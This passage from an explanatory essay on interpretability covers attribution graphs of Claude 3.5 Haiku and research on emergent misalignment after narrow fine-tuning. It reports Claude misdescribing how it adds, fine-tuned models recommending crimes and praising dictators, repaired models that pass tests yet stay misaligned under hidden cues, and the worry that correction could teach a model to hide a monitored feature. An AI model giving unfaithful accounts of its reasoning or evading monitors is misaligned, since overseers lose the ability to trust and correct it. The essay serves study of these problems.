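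Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup feature active in texts without a plus sign. It was active at the point in an astronomical table where an observation began at minute 6 and should end about 39 minutes later, and in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998. They do not yet know how Claude recognizes that a table or a reference calls for addition.

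The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method taught in schools. But the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, including the estimate of the total, which the school method doesn't use. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, while training separately produced the circuits that do the adding, so the two didn't have to match.

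### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes chosen because they revealed something interesting, and even these explain only a small part of what happens inside the model. They can support the claim that Claude plans some of its rhymes, but any claim about how Claude usually works would also need evidence that these cases are typical.

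It is harder to say how well the surrogate imitates Claude. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest surrogate for a small 18-layer research model, without corrections for individual prompts, predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The 50 per cent figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For Haiku, they report an error of 21.7 per cent in the surrogate's reconstruction of the neurons' output, compared with about 11.5 per cent for the small model.

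Attention is a larger gap, because the researchers copy its patterns from Claude without explaining them. They can follow information from one word to another, but they cannot say why Claude moved it. When they ask Claude for the opposite of "small", for example, features for opposites seem to help produce "large" by changing the attention patterns, and the graph cannot show this step. The researchers describe this case as a kind of counterexample to their method.

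The surrogate can also hide steps that the original takes. Ameisen and colleagues used a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's country to be filled in. A different surrogate, which treats each layer separately, had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened one another. In the main surrogate, a feature can contribute to many layers at once, so the chain collapses into the first layer. The resulting graph is much simpler, but it misrepresents the original model if that model does go through the longer series of steps.

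To check the arrows more generally, the researchers compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the influences in the same order. They also made matching changes to the surrogate and the original model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A long chain of arrows therefore deserves less trust than a short one, unless someone has tested its later steps directly.

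In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, its plain-language summary of the two papers, Anthropic admits that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

### Rationalization or idealization

Critics had objected to surrogates before these papers appeared. Much of the argument has been about LIME, which alters an input in many small ways, runs the original model on each version, and fits a simple equation to the resulting classifications to find which parts of the input mattered most. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background.

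Some critics, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, nevertheless distrust such explanations. A surrogate computes something different from the original and sometimes gives a different answer, so they conclude that it offers only a plausible story that may have nothing to do with the real reason for the output. Boris Babic and colleagues call what people get from it "ersatz understanding".

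Defenders of surrogates agree that the two models differ but deny that this rules out understanding. They liken surrogates to scientific idealizations such as the ideal gas. Biologists use a similarly unrealistic model to explain why vampire bats feed unlucky neighbours. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces without sex, which makes it easier to see how sharing benefits the bats over many nights. A good idealization makes a complicated system easier to follow and singles out one causal pattern. It can also indicate that some factors make no important difference, as the ideal gas model does by leaving out the attraction between molecules. These benefits are only evidence that a false model is useful. A mistake can also simplify things, so the model must predict well too.

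The rhyme is a good test because the graph describes steps inside Claude as well as its output. To simplify the graph, the researchers reduce many features to a few groups, such as one for the sound of the rhyme and one for "rabbit". They also focus on the influence of the planned word and leave out most of what makes the line grammatical.

The graph is much less reliable for identifying what makes no difference. A physicist who ignores the attraction between molecules has independent grounds for thinking that it hardly matters in a thin gas. Something missing from a graph may be unimportant, but the surrogate may also have failed to represent it, or it may depend on attention. When researchers see no plan in a poem, for example, they cannot tell whether there was none or they failed to detect it. Error nodes help a little, because they show how much of an answer the features leave unexplained,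 though not what is missing.

Even so, the account of the rhyme is more than a rationalization, because the experiments support its central claim that a candidate for the last word influences the line from the start. If the "rabbit" features had existed only in the surrogate, changing the corresponding activity in Claude should not have produced a new line that led up to "habit". The experiments give less support to each intermediate arrow in the account, for which the surrogate may be a useful simplification or a mistake.

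Claude's account of carrying the 1 is a much better example of a rationalization. It is simple, and it describes a correct procedure for getting 95. But the researchers found no evidence that Claude followed that procedure, and the account leaves out the estimate on which Claude's answer partly depended.

### Several mechanisms for one answer

Even a perfect surrogate might not give a researcher a single connected account of Claude. Lindsey and colleagues found that almost every prompt involved several pathways, some cooperating and others competing. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this is typical of language models. They describe three levels of understanding that a model might have. At the lowest, it has a feature that unites different descriptions of one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. At the next, it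 connects features to represent facts, and at the highest, it has a compact procedure that replaces many separate facts. The levels can coexist, so a model may use a general procedure alongside memorized phrases and rough rules of thumb.

Beckmann and Queloz are discussing what models understand, but their view also bears on what people can understand about models. If several mechanisms each supply part of an answer, a person can still give one connected account of them. In Claude's addition, for example, neither an estimate of 92 nor a final digit of 5 is enough, but anyone who sees how the two fit together can explain why Claude answers 95. This requires giving up the expectation that the model follows a single series of steps.

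A model is harder to explain when several mechanisms can each do the whole job. Queloz and Beckmann return to this problem, with newer evidence, in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (September 2026). In one study, Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2, an older language model, for a small set of connections that could perform a task without the rest. They repeated the search twenty times, discouraging reuse of the same connections, and found several circuits with little in common. Even when a few connections seemed essential, the model could perform the task without any given one of them.

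In another example, GPT-2 completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. Certain parts of the attention mechanism copy the name "Mary" into the answer. When researchers disable one of these parts, others in later layers take over. Disabling a component might therefore have no effect even though the model normally relies on it. The same problem could affect any attempt to explain Claude, including one based on features.

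A researcher who has found one good circuit for a task therefore cannot assume that Claude uses it every time. If that circuit is inactive, she also cannot conclude that Claude is guessing, because another sound circuit may be producing the answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* calls this mistake the localisation fallacy. To understand how the model performs the task in general, she would need to know the main alternative circuits and what makes one take over from another. Such an account could still be systematic, but it would be much longer than a description of one circuit.

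*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a less encouraging possibility, the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, neural networks often track real regularities and predict well, but in a form very different from a scientific theory. Their internal variables do not match the natural variables of the subject, they do not explicitly reduce the subject to more basic principles, and they unify it only weakly. Much of their competence lies in fragments that are each reliable over a limited range. Freeborn is writing about neural networks in general and says language models need separate treatment, so his hypothesis is not a finding about Claude.

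In one of his examples, he trained a small network to reproduce a landscape with a peak, ripples and a crater, all generated by one mathematical formula. Networks of this kind can produce only flat pieces joined at their edges, so the learned landscape is made of many small facets. A person who knew the formula would understand the landscape very well but would not yet understand the network, because it does not use the formula. A faithful account of the network would have to describe how the facets join, and there might be no shorter account.

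If Claude were like this throughout, a single neat account of it would describe the subject Claude had learned about, or the surrogate, rather than Claude itself. Someone could still understand individual fragments and perhaps how neighbouring ones fit together. Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "fractured" because it suggests that something whole has broken. They think several mechanisms can form a unity of their own and can make a model more accurate and robust. Understanding the model depends largely on whether the fragments cooperate in ways a person can learn.

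There is some evidence that an explanation of how the model handles one prompt can help explain how it handles others. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, they found that many of the same features were active. They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, and Claude gave a synonym in the right language in all three cases. The intervention had to be unusually strong, at six times the normal activity, and the three circuits were not identical. Of 27 shared features they examined, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs. Still, someone who understands the English circuit understands a good deal of the other two.

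### How far anyone understands Claude

An attribution graph covers only one prompt. To learn how features interact in general, Ameisen and colleagues also examined the surrogate's weights, which are the same for every prompt. Many of the strongest connections made no sense. Millions of features share the same internal state, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect. When the researchers kept only the features that take part in two-digit sums, most of the connections became intelligible. They could see how features for individual numbers lead to lookup features and then to features for the sum.

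Researchers therefore have a fairly good systematic grasp of how Claude adds small numbers, and a partial grasp of how it writes some couplets. For these tasks they can predict what would happen if conditions changed, such as if there were a different word at the line break. But their explanation of Claude as a whole doesn't cover most prompts, and they can't be sure in advance that they would find a plan when Claude writes another poem. They also have no general account of how Claude selects the mechanisms for a task, so the parts they understand remain mostly separate.

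How well the researchers can defend their explanations also depends on the claim. They can answer a critic who says that Claude always improvises its rhymes by pointing to the interventions at the line break. A critic of the work on addition has a better case. Other researchers have found that language models represent numbers on circles, as the small network did, and have explained addition in terms of waves. Ameisen and colleagues think the two descriptions largely agree, with the estimate and the last digit corresponding to different degrees of precision. But some of their features, such as those for numbers that begin with a 9, do not fit the wave description, and they acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. They can defend the claim that Claude handles the size and the last digit of a sum separately, but it is less clear that their features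 are the natural parts of the process.

### The model's own explanations

Most people who use a language model will never see an attribution graph, but they can ask the model to explain itself. Queloz, in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, argues that such users need systematicity above all. A model's explanations should be consistent with its other statements, support one another, and rest on principles, preferably few. This requires more than the ability to combine ideas in new ways, which allows a model that can handle "John loves Mary" to handle "Mary loves John" too. A model can explain itself whenever asked and still not be systematic in this fuller sense.

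*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* reports a failure by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, from a study by Mancoridis and colleagues. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said no. A user can notice that these answers are inconsistent without access to the model's internals.

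Queloz's demand for systematicity would not have exposed the mistake in Claude's account of how it adds. That account agrees with the answer, with the rules of arithmetic and with anything else Claude is likely to say about carrying. Claude could explain a thousand other sums in the same way, and the explanations would form a consistent system from which a pupil could learn to add, but they would all misdescribe how Claude adds. It is reasonable to demand that what a model says about the world be systematic, but systematicity does not show that what the model says about itself is true.

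Another case that Lindsey and colleagues studied shows why this could matter to a doctor. Their prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache, pain on the right side of her abdomen and slightly abnormal liver tests. Claude proposed asking about visual disturbances. The prompt did not name a disease, but features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active and helped produce this answer. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude instead proposed asking about a loss of appetite, which would fit a disorder of the bile ducts. If Claude had told the doctor that it suspected pre-eclampsia, it would have named a real step in its computation. But the doctor could not have told from the wording alone that this explanation was accurate and the one about carrying the 1 was not.

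## Harmful behaviour after narrow fine-tuning: rival explanations of one finding

Each graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku explains a single answer. Researchers sometimes need to explain something broader, such as why a model's behaviour changed on many subjects at once. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported such a change, which they had discovered by accident. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they briefly trained the finished model further on new examples. All the examples involved computer code, but afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other subjects.

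### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a programming task and the assistant supplied code with an unrequested security flaw, such as one that would let a stranger read a company's database. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers 20 per cent of the time to eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 per cent of the time to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it acts against the values or interests of the people it should serve.

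Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes. The effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, such as for a computer security course. The second control matters more because the assistant supplied the same flawed code, so the code alone cannot explain the harmful answers. The assistant sabotages a trusting user in the original examples but does what the user wants in the control.

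This control may not work for every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model. Between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of its answers were harmful after training on insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8 per cent after training on the teaching version.

### A toxic persona

In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning strengthens a kind of character that the model can already imitate. They first showed that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects produces the effect too, so it does not depend on code. When they asked a model fine-tuned only on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

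To find out what had changed inside the model, they split the activity in its middle layer into 2.1 million features, similar to those in the Claude study. They compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. Then they steered the model by adding a feature's pattern to the model's activity or subtracting it. Adding any one of ten features made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less harmful. The most powerful of the ten responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm.

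This suggests how fine-tuning on a narrow task could change behaviour elsewhere. A model that predicts text from novels, forums and manuals has to distinguish many kinds of speaker. Villains and sarcastic advisers are more likely than helpful assistants to give bad advice, so strengthening the features for such speakers makes the bad advice in the training examples more probable. It also makes threats and criminal suggestions more probable. The teaching control fits this explanation, because a helpful instructor would write flawed code if a class needed it.

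The steering experiments are good evidence that these features help cause the harmful answers, but weaker evidence that the model has taken on a single character. Wang and colleagues found that different features produced different kinds of harm, and that no single feature reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that a persona theory does not predict how coherent the persona will be, or whether the persona accounts for all of the model's behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart.

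Later work has supported the idea that the relevant features exist before fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models and searched a million web documents for texts that activate them. They found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested the idea more directly by looking for persona patterns in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious, so any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description. Nadaf then removed these patterns from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7 per cent to zero,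 while removing random patterns left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona patterns to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers harmful.

These effects are large, but they come from one model. The model without the persona patterns also failed to learn the bad advice in its training examples. The intervention may therefore have prevented it from giving bad advice of any kind. If so, the result does little to explain why bad advice spreads from one subject to another.

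### One direction or several

A second explanation attributes the harmful behaviour to a direction inside the model rather than to a character. To find this direction, researchers treat the numbers in a layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They average the points for harmful answers and the points for harmless ones separately, and the direction runs from the harmless average to the harmful one. In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice had very similar directions, and that they could use the direction from one model to reduce harmful answers in another.

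A shared direction explains why bad medical advice and bad financial advice have such similar effects, but not what the direction represents or why training moves a model along it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether the models also share components. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. In each copy they ranked the attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, by how far each pushed the model's activity in the harmful direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with what the original model would have produced.

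| Subject of the bad advice | Harmful answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, although the test used only nine questions and the effect for medicine was fairly small. Some harmful answers remained in every copy, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

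All three subjects involve giving advice, and the direction may be common only to training of that kind. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions in Olmo-3.1-32B, an openly available model, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposed ones. The directions for bad medical and financial advice scored 0.77 on average, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on medical advice reduced harmful answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. Removing the insecure-code direction from that same model increased them to 15.3 per cent.

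This is a serious problem for the claim that one direction underlies every case, since insecure code was the original case. Wang and colleagues had also found that models trained on insecure code behaved least like the other models. The form of the examples may be partly responsible. Li and colleagues wrote the same training content as requests for advice and as requests for code, and models trained on the code versions gave about half as many harmful answers.

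### Why training might take the general route

Neither explanation makes clear why fine-tuning doesn't produce a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged. Such a model would also fit the training examples. In 2026 Soligo and colleagues argued that a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient*, the general solution is more stable and has lower error.

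Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice. To give bad advice only on medical questions, the model would have to learn a restriction that it wouldn't need if it gave bad advice on every subject. Because the examples include no questions about cars or money, training doesn't penalize bad advice on those subjects.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice many times, varying the schedule that sets the size of each training step. They were looking for a narrower solution, one that fitted the examples equally well but did less harm on other subjects, and found no meaningful difference. This is weak evidence that the general solution is easier to reach, because all the schedules may have led to the same solution and another method might find a different one.

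The claim also doesn't explain why a general change should be easy for these models in particular. On the persona account, features for bad advisers already exist and training only has to strengthen them. But *Position* (2026) reports a result that is hard to explain this way. Fine-tuning a model on odd aesthetic preferences, with no malicious content, made 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers harmful. In a similar dataset that Li and colleagues used, the assistant admits to liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Someone could reply that fictional characters with strange tastes tend to be contrarian, but a reply like that is too easy to invent after seeing the result.

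### Distance from the training examples

Li and colleagues think that talk of personas makes the effect seem more mysterious than it is. They collected 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activity for each question was from its average activity for the training examples. After fine-tuning, the closer questions tended to get more harmful answers. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always decreased with distance.

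They then compared this with instructing the original model to be evil. On average, the harm from that instruction was unrelated to distance. They conclude that fine-tuning does not switch the model to an evil character, because such a character would presumably be evil about everything.

The correlation overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the layer where the method worked best. The comparison with the evil instruction also varies across the four models. In Olmo, the instruction produced almost the same correlation with distance as fine-tuning did (−0.66 and −0.65).

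Distance from the fine-tuning data can explain how far a change in behaviour spreads, but not what the change is. Fine-tuning on good medical advice would presumably also affect answers to similar questions most. An explanation of emergent misalignment still has to account for why fine-tuning on insecure code can lead a model to praise dictators.

### Whether the explanations compete

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the questions each group is answering. The claim that general changes are easier is about training. The persona features and the shared direction are about what training changed inside the model, and the attention heads are some of the parts that carry out the change. Distance is about which questions the change affects. These could all describe one process at different levels. On this account, the original training gives a model features for different kinds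 of speaker, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens some of them because that is an easy way to fit the examples. The effect is greatest on questions that resemble the examples.

Some of these explanations still conflict. If the directions for insecure code and medical advice are unrelated in Olmo, that model has no single direction for emergent misalignment. It is also unresolved whether fine-tuning selects a character or blurs the boundaries between characters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for the broad effect as contested.

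### How well anyone understands the behaviour

An explanation of why fine-tuning made a model harmful does not by itself explain how the model now produces harmful answers. In Nadaf's experiments, removing the persona patterns throughout fine-tuning prevented all the harmful answers, but removing them after fine-tuning prevented only about 36 per cent. Either the finished model has other ways to produce harmful answers, or the later removal was a weaker intervention, and Nadaf's results do not show which.

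The combined account is fairly comprehensive about training. It covers several subjects and models, and a researcher can use it to predict what will happen if she blocks the persona patterns, but not that a fondness for bad recorder playing would make a model harmful, or how many harmful answers a new set of examples would cause. It covers the finished model less well. She can predict that strengthening the toxic persona feature will produce more harmful answers, but not which questions will get them. Li and colleagues found that adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answer was, and distance from the training examples did not predict these changes.

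A researcher's systematic grasp is weaker still. She can connect the training examples with certain features, and those features with harmful answers in general. But none of these studies traces the steps from the toxic persona feature to the suggestion to rob a bank, in the way that attribution graphs were used to trace how a model produced a rhyme. Wang and colleagues say that explaining how such features interact may require a deeper investigation, perhaps of circuits.

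How well she can defend the account depends on what the critic doubts. If the critic thinks the features are a harmless by-product of fine-tuning, she can point to the steering experiments. If he says "persona" is only a name for whatever makes bad answers more likely, the best evidence against him is that Nadaf found the patterns by changing only the description of the speaker. She has no good reply yet to the results on insecure code in Olmo.

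### Prediction and repair

Even this incomplete account has been useful. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. Harmful answers appeared when a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was incorrect. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were incorrect, although the model gave no harmful answers in the usual tests at that level. A developer who monitored the feature could therefore have noticed the problem before harmful answers appeared in those tests.

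The model trained on insecure code was also easy to repair. After further training on about 120 examples of secure code, it gave harmful answers only 0.1 per cent of the time. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the rate to 0.5 per cent. The researchers could do this without knowing how the model produced harmful answers. But the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, so the health advice had mainly stopped the harmful behaviour from spreading beyond code.

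Other researchers have found reasons to distrust quick repairs. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to cure a model almost immediately. Most of this effect depended on response lengths in the training data, and once the researchers evened these out, the model could become misaligned again. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies, one of which is further fine-tuning on helpful and harmless examples. After each, a model could pass the standard tests and still be as broadly misaligned as an untreated model when a prompt contained the right cue.

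A plausible remedy can make harmful behaviour worse. Nadaf describes a study by Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning. Harmful answers rose from 24 to 51 per cent. They attribute the rise to training compensating for steering that pushed the model too far the other way. They ran each condition only once, on a different model from Nadaf's, so the result is tentative. Still, someone who knew only that persona features cause harmful answers would have expected both removing those features and steering away from them to help.

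### Understanding as successful use

These results raise the question of whether developers should try to understand models, or only to predict and repair them reliably. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, thinks this is a false choice, because he ties understanding to success in using a system. On his view, a person shows that she understands a model by correctly inferring what it would do under other conditions, or by fixing it, improving it or exploiting its weaknesses. How much success is enough depends on who she is and what she needs the model for.

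Páez's best argument is that nobody could meet the alternative standard, under which only a completely true explanation provides understanding. Scientific explanations are supposed to be true, but a simplified account of a neural network is never entirely true. As Cynthia Rudin points out, an explanation that matched the original model completely would be the original model. Under the alternative standard, a doctor or a bank clerk could never understand the systems they use. Páez's standard allows them to, and other people can check whether they meet it.

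Páez also argues that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, so nobody can know that an explanation mentioning them is true. This argument is weaker. He is right that training could have produced many different networks with similar accuracy, but a finished network has only one set of weights, which anyone with the file can read. Working out what the weights do together is harder, as Páez also says.

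Whether someone understands a model with emergent misalignment depends heavily on what counts as success. Suppose an engineer repairs such a model with 120 good examples and it passes every standard test. She understands the model if being able to fix it is enough. But she may have no idea whether it will become harmful again when a prompt contains some unusual cue. If she must also be able to draw correct conclusions about such conditions, she doesn't understand the model well, and to do better she would need an account of its workings that is at least partly true. Páez counts both abilities as signs of understanding, but the second is much more demanding and is close to what the three-part account means by a comprehensive explanation.

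### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree in a similar way about what to work on. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue for pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing methods that help with practical problems and judging them by the results. The early warning from the toxic persona feature is a good example of what this approach can achieve. OpenAI's researchers had that warning within four months of the original finding, without tracing any circuits.

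Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test provides a little information, and together they can mislead. A debugger shows what the program is doing at every step, and programmers who start using one often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from today's, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

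Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards this aim even without an exact definition of full understanding. One test is whether a model still performs a task when researchers disable everything outside the circuit that is supposed to explain it. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain a simple behaviour. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller components. However, they did this by training new models with very few connections, and most other parts of those models are much harder to interpret. Gao concedes that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

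A commenter on Gao's post objects that full understanding is impossible for a human, because a model contains too much detail about the world. Even someone answering one question at a time can't be certain of an answer without ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. They could settle for an answer that is probably right, but the commenter doubts this would differ from pragmatic interpretability. The way models compensate for damage supports the objection. GPT-2, for example, compensates when researchers disable the parts that copy a name. Gao admits that full understanding may not be possible.

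Another commenter gives a better reason to keep trying. If developers use a pragmatic signal to correct a model, they may train the model to hide the signal rather than to behave well. For example, correcting a model with the toxic persona feature might produce one that gives harmful answers while the feature stays inactive. None of these studies shows this happening with emergent misalignment, but the possibility is hard to dismiss when a repaired model can pass its tests and still respond to a hidden cue.

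How much explanation a developer needs therefore depends on what she has to decide. If she wants to know whether fine-tuning did any damage, a feature that gives early warning may be enough. If she wants to release a repaired model widely, she needs to know how it will respond to prompts nobody has tried. For that, she would have to know what the repair changed and what in the model can still produce the harmful answers, but she would not have to explain every sentence the model can write.
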